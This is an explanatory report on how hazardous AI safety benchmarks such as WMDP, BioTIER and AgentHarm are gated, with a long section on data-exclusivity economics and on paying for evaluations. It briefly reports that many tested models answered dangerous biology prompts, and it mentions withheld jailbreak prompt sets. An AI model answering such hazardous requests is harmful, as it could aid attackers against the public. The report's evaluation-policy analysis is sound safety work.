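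The replies therefore need protection as well. BioTIER uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to judge other models' replies, so any dangerous answers ordinarily go to those companies too. SPIKE-Bench, which tests whether models will design toxins, does not release any generated sequence that its screening identifies as a plausible toxin.

A test's findings can also be hazardous. Most of the 52 models tested answered every BioTIER prompt on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues identify only by a code. Developers need the theme's name to fix the gap, but if it were published, attackers would know what to ask about.

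### Publishing a safer substitute

Test makers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing questions that are close to the dangerous material but don't contain it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this for biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their public questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of something hazardous. They argued that private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse.

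The dataset's makers removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers advised on US export controls. The makers kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private set.

The researchers used that set to test the substitute. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public biology ones, both before and after the researchers trained them to lose hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The public questions have also been online since 2024. If a newer model did much better on them than on the private ones, that would suggest they were no longer a reliable substitute.

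Substitute test material is better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. To find out whether a high-scoring model can do so, an evaluator may have to use more dangerous material.

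Agent tests can instead replace real tools with imitations. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models explicitly malicious tasks, but an email the model "sends" with its imitation tools goes nowhere. The release plan for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models reveal about hazardous biology, replaces restricted details in the prompts with placeholders. Outsiders can then examine the scenarios and scoring rules, but they can't fully repeat the test without those details.

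### How four datasets are divided

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, after some were dropped. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) sets out the terms for SPIKE-Bench.

| Dataset | Public part | Restricted part | Who can use the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | 122 sensitive biology questions | The makers |
| AgentHarm | 308 agent tasks | 132 agent tasks | The makers |
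| SPIKE-Bench | Testing code | Prompt sets | Verified researchers, after individual review |
| WildJailbreak | General description | Adversarial prompts | Applicants who complete a form and accept the Allen Institute's guidelines |

AgentHarm withholds 132 tasks to prevent contamination, and nothing suggests that they are more dangerous than its public ones. It runs them on its own copies of commercial models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which does not pass the prompts to the models' developers. AgentHarm could publish these tasks once it had replacements. WMDP can't do the same with its 122 withheld questions, because they would be just as hazardous after the test was obsolete.

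### Designing a gate

The weakest access controls check almost nothing. According to Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, anyone who accepts the institute's guidelines and completes a form automatically gets access to the model, which detects harmful prompts. This creates a record of who agreed to the terms, but an applicant can lie. GuidedBench applicants are also asked how they plan to use the data, and the listed intended uses are safety evaluation, red teaming, education and defensive research.

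SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built BioTIER, asks for more before it shares the collection of biology papers used with WMDP. In its form, SecureBio requires applicants to list their institutions and every collaborator who may have access, and asks academics to name their principal investigator. Applicants also promise not to pass the collection to anyone else without permission. SecureBio tells them to write if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, so the vetting is probably quick. This level of vetting seems reasonable for a collection of papers but would be too little for an answer key on enhancing pathogens.

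Requiring applicants to belong to an institution is a crude test of trustworthiness, because it excludes competent independent researchers and admits careless people at large universities. It would be better to ask applicants for evidence of relevant work, check it with someone who knows them, approve a particular project for a limited time, and release only what that project needs. A researcher studying why models refuse requests may need the prompts but not the answers, while one checking the answer key may need only a sample of both. UK AISI follows a similar principle internally, keeping named lists of staff who may see sensitive material and limiting access to those who need it.

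A holder can log who opens which items and slow down bulk downloads. These controls work better for large databases than for tests, since someone can photograph 50 questions on a screen. The holder can also mark each copy so that a leak is traceable. If 20 items each have two equally good wordings, the holder can make 2²⁰, or about a million, distinguishable versions of the test. But the differences in wording might affect scores, and a leaker who paraphrased everything would erase the mark.

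Applicants also need a timely answer. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, which covers restricted uses of biology models rather than test data, says reviews may take up to 30 days. An applicant who waited that long to investigate a weakness could end up testing a noticeably different system. Between May and early July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous BioTIER prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

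An applicant who is refused access should be told why and be able to appeal to someone other than the holder. Otherwise a holder that depends on a developer's money could turn away that developer's critics and give safety as the reason.

Restrictions also need a review date. Some material becomes less sensitive as textbooks cover it or defences improve, but a fixed release date would apply whether or not that had happened. Reviewers may also find that the original judgment was too cautious. After comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, WMDP dropped some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse.

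### When one copy escapes

Suppose a student accepts the terms for a gated set, downloads it, and uploads it to a public page so a colleague can run it. The student has broken the agreement, perhaps having forgotten it, but the terms don't bind a company whose crawler later collects the data from the ungated page.

Copying a dataset takes little effort. One Hugging Face user's *AgentHarm* page is labelled "Duplicated from" the British institute's original. That original was public, so the copy did no obvious harm, but the maker of a gated dataset would have no control over a copy like this.

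WMDP's makers put a password on some of their download files and printed it beside the links, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. This is a sensible way to keep out crawlers, which generally don't enter passwords, but it doesn't keep out people, and the protection ends once someone unpacks a file and posts the contents. When the makers removed questions from WMDP, they could only ask users to download it again, and old copies still contain those questions. If the makers had removed them for being dangerous, they would have had no way to recall them.

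The number of recipients therefore matters as much as the wording of the licence. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking or misusing the material, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 5 recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is an invented figure, and vetting should lower the risk, but the vetting has to be very good if hundreds of people are given access. For the most hazardous items, it is safer to let researchers submit a model or an analysis program and receive only the results.

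### Tiers for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of restrictions on data used to train biological AI models, with stricter controls for more dangerous data. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

| Level | Data covered | Main control |
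|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything outside the levels below | None |
| 1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Transmission, severity and resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
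| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Advance screening |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in secure computing environments, where they could run their programs on the data but take out only results that had been checked. The rules would cover newly created data and apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

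There is some evidence that withholding data limits what models can do. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on viruses that infect humans. Further training on human viruses improved its predictions. Leaving data out therefore works only until someone else trains the model on it, which is the argument for controlling the data itself.

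The proposal assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Some models already predict from genetic sequences how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels protect. If models can generalise from less restricted data, the levels will burden researchers without stopping much.

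Experience with gated data is also discouraging. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and an independent board to write clear rules. They also want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, because small laboratories could not afford their own. Even then, the scheme would work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopted something similar.

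Safety evaluators could borrow the idea of levels but would need different boundaries between them. The original levels are based on what a model might learn from large amounts of data, whereas a single test answer can help a human reader. A holder would have to grade each item by what it reveals, and might put a question and its answer at different levels.

### Who pays for the secrecy

Much of the burden of restricting dangerous test material falls on outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that developers cite internal red teaming to promote their models' safety, but do not release evaluations that others could repeat. Access to the prompts would not fully solve this. The brief found that leading developers' terms prohibited much independent safety testing, so a researcher who was given access to a dataset could still lose their account for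 using its prompts. It proposes a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to punish good-faith testing.

Access restrictions can also keep tests from the developers who most need them. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers for use before they release a model. In BioTIER's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, while no model with downloadable weights refused more than 47.1%. If a holder admits only developers it already knows, the makers of the least protected models may have to write their own tests, which a small company may not be able to afford.

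Restrictions meant for dangerous test material can also cover material that is not dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 tasks. Two paired examples are public, and the rest are under restricted access, "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". Yet Marshall and colleagues describe 61 of the tasks as routine research and only 46 as concealing a hazard. There may be good reasons to withhold the routine tasks, such as preventing contamination or hiding clues to their dangerous counterparts, but the general appeal to biosecurity does not explain those reasons.

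A holder can answer this suspicion by stating how many items it withholds because they are dangerous and how many to keep scores reliable, and by having outside experts judge whether each item is dangerous. WMDP came close to this by using expert checks and reporting how many questions it withheld.

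## Do exclusive rights in data lead to more data being made?

Contamination and danger are reasons to withhold an existing test. The economic argument for exclusive control is that fewer people would pay to make a test if anyone could then use it.

An exclusive right in data lets its holder stop others from using the data without permission. It could affect how much data people produce, how good the data are, and how much others do with them. Evidence about one of these effects can be of little use in judging the others. For example, a right might double the number of databases while halving the research that people do with each one.

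Nobody has tested whether exclusive rights lead to more safety tests being made, but economists and officials have studied the effects of such rights on commercial databases, gene sequences, research mice and satellite images. They have better evidence on how the rights affect reuse than on whether they increase production.

### The argument for exclusivity

Suppose a company could spend $2 million collecting the accident records of every factory in a country. A rival could copy the database for almost nothing and sell it cheaply. The company would have to match the rival's price and would never recover its $2 million. If it foresees this, it won't collect the records, and customers who would have paid for them will go without.

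A right to stop copying solves this problem, but it also keeps some people from using the data, because the holder will charge more than it costs to supply another copy. The right is worth having only if the extra databases it leads people to make are worth more than the use it prevents.

The argument for exclusive rights is strongest for data that are expensive to gather, easy to copy and impossible to sell without revealing them. It is much weaker when the maker would have produced the data anyway, because a government paid for them, a scientist wanted the credit, or they were a by-product of other work. In those cases, the right burdens users without producing new data.

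### Europe's database right

The United States and the European Union took opposite approaches to exclusive rights in data in the 1990s. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy listings from a telephone company's directory. The company had worked to compile them, but copyright requires some originality, and an alphabetical list of subscribers has none. American database makers have since had to rely mainly on contracts, technical barriers and secrecy. Congress considered several bills to give them a special right but passed none.

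Before the Database Directive, Britain and Ireland granted copyright in databases for the labour and expense of making them, while France and the Netherlands required some sign of the author's personality. *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive* cites an estimate that Britain, which had the largest database industry in Europe, held half of the European market for online database services in 1992. EU officials saw this as a sign that stronger protection encouraged production, although British firms also had the advantage of working in English.

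The EU's 1996 Database Directive created a new right for databases with no originality. A maker qualifies by investing substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, and can then stop others from extracting or republishing all or a substantial part of them for 15 years. A substantial new investment starts another term. Makers don't have to register, but they must be based in the EU. Lawful users may still take insubstantial parts, whatever their contracts say. Agence Europe's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2005) lists telephone directories, music charts and football listings among the collections that might benefit.

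The EU's highest court narrowed the right in 2004. It ruled that money a racing body spends drawing up the list of horses for a race does not count towards qualifying for the right, because it is spent creating data rather than obtaining them. The same reasoning excludes football fixture lists. This fits the incentive argument, since a football league has to draw up its fixtures whether or not it can stop others from copying them.

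One purpose of the right was to help Europe catch up with the United States in database production. The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) looked for this effect using an industry survey and the Gale Directory of Databases, which lists databases from around the world. The Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) updated the comparison.

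Europe fell further behind the United States. Its share of the listed databases dropped from 33% in 2002 to 24% in 2004, while the US share rose from 62% to 72%. In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases published in Europe and 14,604 in the United States, or about 3.1 American databases for every European one, compared with 1.9 in 2002 and 3.0 in 2004. The Commission concluded in both evaluations that the right had no proven effect on production, and in 2018 it also warned that it had little evidence.

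The warning was justified. Makers don't register their databases, so nobody knows how many exist. The directory mostly covers databases that publishers sell, and counting its entries gives a list of 500 companies the same weight as an archive of 50 million documents. The Commission asked the industry for better statistics and received none.

The timing is also hard to interpret. European listings fell between 2001 and 2004, just after most member states had put the directive into national law, but were much higher by 2008, after the court had narrowed the right. The Commission's explanation, that publishers were moving old databases online, is more likely than the idea that weaker protection produces more databases. If the spread of the internet could cause swings this large, it could also hide a modest effect of the right in either direction.

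American database makers could still protect their data with contracts and passwords. The comparison therefore measures what a property right adds to those methods, and can't show what would happen if makers had no way to exclude anyone. European users reported that prices and contract terms worried them more than the database right did.

### What database owners said

Owners valued the right more than these counts suggest. In the Commission's public consultation, 50.8% of owners agreed that the right encouraged investment in information processing or stimulated database production. Among all respondents, 41.3% agreed and 45.2% disagreed.

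Supporters' best argument for the right was that it also covers people who have signed no contract, such as someone who uses software to copy the contents of a public website. Makers of gated datasets have the same problem with reposted copies.

However, in a separate survey for the Commission, most database makers said the right had not influenced their investment in collecting data, setting up the database or checking its contents. Legal experts added that the right generally plays no part in licences and that owners use it mainly in disputes. It may therefore help owners in court even if it did not lead anyone to build a database.

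Neither group of respondents was large or representative. The consultation drew only 113 replies, many from publishers, and owners had an interest in keeping a right that put little burden on them. Their answers about their own investment are more persuasive than their general support for the right, because those answers went against that interest.

### Celera's two years of control

The sequencing of the human genome provides much better evidence about reuse. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, posted each new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, traced what happened to the genes that Celera sequenced first.

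Celera controlled its data through contracts. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Some drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and make them free. Celera's terms covered 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for up to two years.

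Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

These gaps are larger than the effect of Celera's terms because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. Williams confirmed this by counting papers from before 2001, then made two fairer comparisons.

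One analysis followed each gene over time. While a gene was under Celera's terms, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it, a reduction of about 45% relative to the average gene. The chance that they had found any link between the gene and a trait was 8.3 percentage points (about 22%) lower.

The other comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it would be freed, so the extra year of Celera's control was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers, but knowledge about the genes freed in 2003 stayed behind for years. The data were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Across all the comparisons, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%.

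Celera may not have licensed every profitable use of its data, even though both sides would have gained. A drug company would want to agree terms before spending money on a new test, because afterwards Celera could demand most of the profit. But a study of the chemical and drug industries found that companies had signed only 23% of their licences in advance. Celera may also not have known what a test would cost to develop, so it could have lost a deal by asking too much.

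It is still unclear whether Celera's exclusivity was harmful overall. The company may have entered the race only because it expected to sell its data. After Celera was founded in 1998, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003. If competition from Celera caused that, the benefit of having every gene sooner could easily outweigh the delay to research on 6% of them. Williams did not estimate this benefit, but suggested that a lump-sum payment might have rewarded Celera without restricting its data.

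### Why gene patents had a different result

Patents on genes seem not to have slowed research in the same way. In a 2019 paper, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. Some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so whether a gene gets a patent is partly luck, and Sampat and Williams used this variation as a second test. With both methods, they found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later research or products.

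One plausible explanation is that a patent application discloses the gene's sequence, whereas Celera's contracts controlled access to the data. If so, restrictions on access hold back later work more than ownership does. For safety tests, the terms on which a custodian gives other evaluators access would then matter more than who has legal title.

### Opening up the research mice

DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of making genetically engineered mice. Academics who wanted to use them needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms in 1998 and 1999. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

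Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this change as a natural experiment. They linked 2,171 kinds of mouse to the papers that first described them and tracked how often later papers cited each one. About a tenth of the mice were made with DuPont's two methods. The rest, made mainly with a common technique called knock-out, served as a comparison because access to them had not changed.

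Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found a 20 to 40% increase in citations, close to the Celera estimate. The 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues) found that most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. Their papers also had more keywords that nobody had previously connected with the mouse, which suggests that the researchers were asking new questions.

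Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were hard to obtain, while researchers could get Onco mice but needed a separate licence as their work moved towards applications. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice rose in basic research journals and citations to Onco mice rose in applied ones. Each agreement thus seems to have led to more of the kind of work that the old terms had restricted.

The study also looked at production, which most research on reuse does not. Murray and colleagues found that openness had not reduced the creation of new engineered mice. The draft offers a model of why this might happen, in which one researcher completes the first stage of a project and somebody else must complete the second. In a slightly rearranged form, the project is worth this much at the outset:

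p × A × (pV − w − ψ) − w

Here p is the chance that each stage succeeds, V is the value of the final product, w is each researcher's wage, A is the chance that someone suitable takes up the second stage, and ψ (psi) is the extra share the second researcher can keep because access is open. Openness increases ψ, which makes the first stage less rewarding, but it also increases A.

Suppose that V is $100,000, p is one half and w is $5,000. With closed access, ψ is zero and there is a 40% chance of finding a second researcher, so the project is worth $4,000. If openness costs the first researcher $10,000 in ψ but raises that chance to 80%, the project is worth $9,000. If the chance rises only to 50%, the project is worth $3,750, which is less than under closed access. Openness can therefore encourage or discourage the original work, depending on how much it raises the chance of finding a second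 researcher.

The mouse result is encouraging, but it mostly concerns academics, who make new mice for their own research and gain when others cite their work. DuPont's methods already existed when the terms changed, so the result doesn't show whether a company would pay to invent the next method after seeing DuPont give up income from universities.

### Cheaper satellite images

Satellite images show how much an access policy can matter when the data already exist. The US government launched the Landsat programme in 1972 and handed it in 1985 to a private operator that charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. In 1995 the programme returned to the government, which cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so even a researcher who bought them all saved at least $11,400.

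Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 Landsat publications. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good images in 1985 with blocks that had few. Clouds and technical faults had caused much of this difference. The 1995 policy that made images cheaper should have helped most where there were plenty to buy. Simply counting all publications before and after 1995 would have mixed the policy's effect with the growth of environmental science.

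After 1995, the number of papers about the well-covered blocks tripled relative to the other blocks. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, although these were rare, at about one for every 500 blocks a year. The results held when the researchers excluded China, where science was growing fast, and when they compared Landsat papers with other environmental research.

Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 study locations, twice as many as papers by established users. After accounting for how many papers each group wrote, newcomers' papers were 15% more likely to introduce a location. Some newcomers also studied different subjects. Researchers in China, for example, used the images to study the freshwater snails that spread an infectious disease in Sichuan.

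We can't learn from Landsat whether exclusivity produces more data, because the government paid for the satellites throughout. We also can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of free sharing, since both came at once.

### Does exclusivity make data better?

The increase in highly cited Landsat papers concerns the quality of research using the images, which were themselves no better than before. Less evidence exists on whether exclusivity improves the data itself, and it suggests that exclusivity helps by protecting makers from having to race rivals rather than from being copied.

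Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public databank that records objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that the proteins with the most scientific promise attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

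A team that fears losing credit for the first major test of AI-assisted hacking may skip a second review of the answer key, which is a reason to give it some protected time to finish its work. But owning the dataset would not remove that pressure, because a rival could still write its own test and publish first. A grant that pays for the review, or a journal that also gives credit to the second team, would address the pressure more directly.

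A data holder that sells access also has a commercial reason to correct mistakes if customers can notice them. A company that bought a faulty gene sequence from Celera could discover the error in its laboratory. People who rely on a secret test's scores can't check the test itself, so its owner has less reason to look for errors.

### What carries over to safety tests

The reuse findings don't imply that every safety test should be public. A refusal test may be worthless once one developer has trained on it, whereas gene sequences and satellite images stay just as useful however many people use them. Williams found a 20 to 30% loss from restricting data that extra use could not damage, so that figure doesn't carry over to tests.

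But much valuable reuse of a test doesn't require publishing it. A second evaluator could repeat a run, an auditor could check the answer key, or a researcher could try the items on an open model without sending them to a developer. An exclusive owner can block any of this, even when the risk of contamination is low. Celera's example suggests that some of this reuse wouldn't happen simply because the parties couldn't agree on terms. A short standard agreement, like the form that replaced DuPont's licences, would help evaluators who have already passed any necessary vetting.

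Access for newcomers may be especially useful because evaluators can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. The scientists who knew about the snails in Sichuan were not established Landsat users. Similarly, a researcher in Nairobi might notice that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili. The dataset's holder could let that researcher inspect the test's coverage and propose new items without publishing the existing ones.

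A new legal right would probably do little to increase the production of withheld test sets, because their makers can already exclude others by keeping them secret. Suppose a laboratory could write a hazardous-biology test for $1 million and expects to earn $700,000 by keeping it secret and charging developers for evaluations. A right to sue copiers might add $50,000 to that income, which still wouldn't cover the cost. If the laboratory expected to earn $1.2 million from secrecy alone, it would write the test without the right. An extra $50,000 would change the decision only if the expected income from secrecy was between $950,000 and $1 million.

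Europe's database right would fit many safety tests badly. Experts who write 600 new questions are creating data, and after the 2004 ruling the cost of writing those questions, and of checking them during writing, may not count towards the required investment. If so, the right would be hardest to obtain for the tests that take the most expert labour. Someone who collects existing jailbreak prompts from forums and verifies them has a better claim. The 15-year term is also far longer than the useful life of most AI tests, and a maker that kept investing in new items might be able to renew it repeatedly.

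Drug regulation provides a more suitable kind of temporary exclusivity. In the United States, the maker of a drug with a new active ingredient generally gets five years in which competitors can't rely on its trial data to win approval for copies. The regulator can read the data from the start, and competitors may run their own trials. A government could let the maker of a new safety test charge for its official use for two years, provided that regulators and auditors could inspect every item. This would reward the maker without letting it hide mistakes.

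Rewards based on sales also work less well for safety tests, because a developer that pays for an evaluation may prefer one that its model is likely to pass. Celera's customers wanted accurate sequences, so it could earn more by making a better product. When a test stops a dangerous release, the main beneficiaries are members of the public, who don't buy evaluations. Stronger exclusive rights could therefore lead to more tests that developers like while leaving the most important dangers untested.

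FrontierMath is some evidence that control can help get a test made, because OpenAI might have refused to pay for a test that everyone could see. But OpenAI got its ownership and special access through an ordinary contract, so no new property right was needed. WMDP and AgentHarm published most of their items for free, so they can't have depended on sales of those items to cover their costs.

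## How can safety evaluations be paid for, and who ends up owning them?

Somebody has to pay for a test even if its makers give it away. The developer of the tested model learns from the result, but so do its rivals, its customers, insurers and governments. People who never use the model also benefit if the result stops a bad release. Each would prefer someone else to pay, and anyone can run a public test without contributing.

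Suppose a set of 400 expert-written tasks costs $400,000, and five developers would each pay up to $120,000 for its results. The results are worth $600,000 to them in total, so the set is worth making, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $280,000. If the results were also worth $1 million to people outside the industry, even a $1.5 million set would be worth making, but the developers together would pay at most $600,000 for it.

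Companies buy some kinds of testing, such as checks that matter to their own customers. The market for tests of wider risks is much smaller, and Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that these tests therefore depend on grants and state contracts.

### What tests cost to make

The original version of WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, cost Li and colleagues more than $200,000, or about $48 a question. Longer tasks cost more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, cost $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation and five 109-minute reviews per task, paid at the occupation's average wage. This comes to about 12,000 hours of reviewing, or $429 a task. The true cost was probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the time spent drafting the tasks.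 Although GDPval is not a safety test, a test of laboratory troubleshooting would need similar amounts of specialists' time.

Software can produce some safety tests cheaply. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harmful behaviour by coding agents, spent $1,224 on model fees to generate and score 1,046 candidate tasks. It kept 150 of them, at about $8 per kept task. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) reports taking one week and $1.34 in fees to build a test for models that handle images. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries.

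A single laboratory can afford tests like these, so funding is mainly a problem in subjects where an expert must judge whether an answer would work. The cheap method would ordinarily send a private test set to AI developers' servers before its first official use, because it runs candidate tasks on their models. *VeriHarm-Bench* spent 70% of its money on these runs, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

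Secret sets also need regular replacement, so a one-off payment is enough to create one but not to keep it useful. At the $1,000 an item assumed in the example, a holder that retires and publishes 150 items a year needs $150,000 a year to replace them.

### Who gets what under each arrangement

The table shows the usual result of seven ways of paying, although a contract can change almost any entry.

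| Source of money | Who usually gets title | Who can block publication of results | What the maker is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission by a developer | The developer | The developer, unless the contract lets the maker publish | Satisfying the client |
| Sale of private testing | The maker | Often the customer | Repeat business |
| Philanthropic grant | The maker | Usually only the maker | Work that impresses funders |
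| Government contract | The government, or the maker with broad rights for the government | The agency | Meeting the specification |
| Consortium dues | The consortium | The members, through its rules | Keeping members |
| Prize | The organiser, under the entry terms | The organiser | Items that satisfy the prize rules |
| Levy on developers | Whoever the law names | The public body that spends the money | Whatever that body chooses to fund |

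### Topping up a commission with a grant

A foundation could solve the problem in the example by offering $300,000 if one developer pays the remaining $100,000. A developer that values the results at $120,000 should accept. But under an ordinary commission, this developer would own the whole set after paying a quarter of the cost, and could refuse to let its four rivals use it. The foundation can prevent this by attaching conditions to its money. For instance, it could require the maker to keep ownership of the set, sell testing to every developer on the same terms, and publish scores without needing anyone's consent.

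FrontierMath had mixed funding of this sort. OpenAI commissioned it, but Epoch AI also discloses that the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot and lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for improvements in March 2025. If the grant paid for better problems or corrections, a charity was paying to improve OpenAI's property.

Grants can also cover the full cost. For example, in January 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. The maker then doesn't have to please a client, but still has to please funders. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to use evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying to bring income to their sister organisations.

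Leicht also argues that dramatic findings about what a model can do attract more attention than careful measurements of how often it misbehaves. An evaluation maker that relies on grants may therefore favour alarming results. Some developers may not mind, because such results also publicise how powerful their models are.

### Sharing the cost through dues

If all five developers pay $80,000, each comes out $40,000 ahead. If only four pay, at $100,000 each, they still gain $20,000 each, and the fifth can read the published results for free. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold out. But if two hold out, the remaining three would have to pay about $133,000 each, which is more than the results are worth to them, and the plan fails. An agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed removes the incentive to hold out.

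Under this arrangement, the companies being tested jointly control the test. If decisions need a simple majority, three of the five can block a harder version.

MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members, has a version of this problem. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, companies with at least 500 employees paid $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same amount, before an increase due in June 2025. Academics join free and can vote. Large government bodies and non-profits pay the company rate but have no vote, so a safety regulator that joined would have less formal power than the developers it oversees. However, the working group on AI risk is open to non-members, and the dues support many projects besides safety.

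The consortium's safety test, AILuminate, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones in each language. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says that developers may practise on the first set but can publish results under the MLCommons name only from the official test. For the first version, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and also offered sponsors "the option to be included in the public results", as MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* puts it. A sponsor that MLCommons had not chosen could therefore stay out of the public results if it expected a poor grade.

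### Public contracts and levies

A government can pay the whole $400,000 without waiting for the developers to agree, and can count the benefit to the public when deciding whether to fund the test. It usually asks for extensive rights in return. In a 2011 model contract from the European Commission, the contractor's price includes payment for any transfer of rights to the Union. US federal contracts can also give the government unlimited rights in data first produced under them.

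The Commission has used this route for safety tests. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots to help enforce the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. In its tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". A group led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which involves three years of work, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

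SecureBio will develop biological tests for that group, and SecureBio (2026) mentions an earlier award for such work from CAISI in the United States. If both governments insist on exclusive rights, SecureBio will have to write two sets of tests when one might have been enough. Two sets would cost taxpayers more, but a leak from one government would not ruin the other's test.

An agency that controls publication may have reasons to withhold a bad result, such as protecting a national champion. Its contractors are paid to meet a specification, so they have little incentive to look for dangers that officials left out of it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say that having government institutes develop evaluations offers security and independence. But they warn that it is expensive and does little to build up outside evaluators, who would be needed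 if the institutes lost their budgets.

The government could recover its $400,000 by charging each developer $80,000. This levy would cost developers the same as the dues, but it is mandatory and doesn't give them a vote. Thurnherr and colleagues provide the main argument for it. Developers stand to gain most from advanced AI, so they should arguably pay most of the cost of evaluation, but letting them run the evaluations themselves creates a conflict of interest.

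The researchers do not design a levy, and the details would be contentious. A flat charge of $80,000 is trivial for the largest developers but could be a serious burden on a small one, so a charge based on revenue seems fairer. If developers control the body that spends the money, a levy won't keep them from controlling the test.

### Selling tests and offering prizes

A maker can keep its test and charge developers for each run. In the example, it would break even if all five developers paid $80,000 each. But a developer can usually decline to buy, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on repeat customers may give favourable assessments. To reduce this dependence, they suggest that a public body could negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf.

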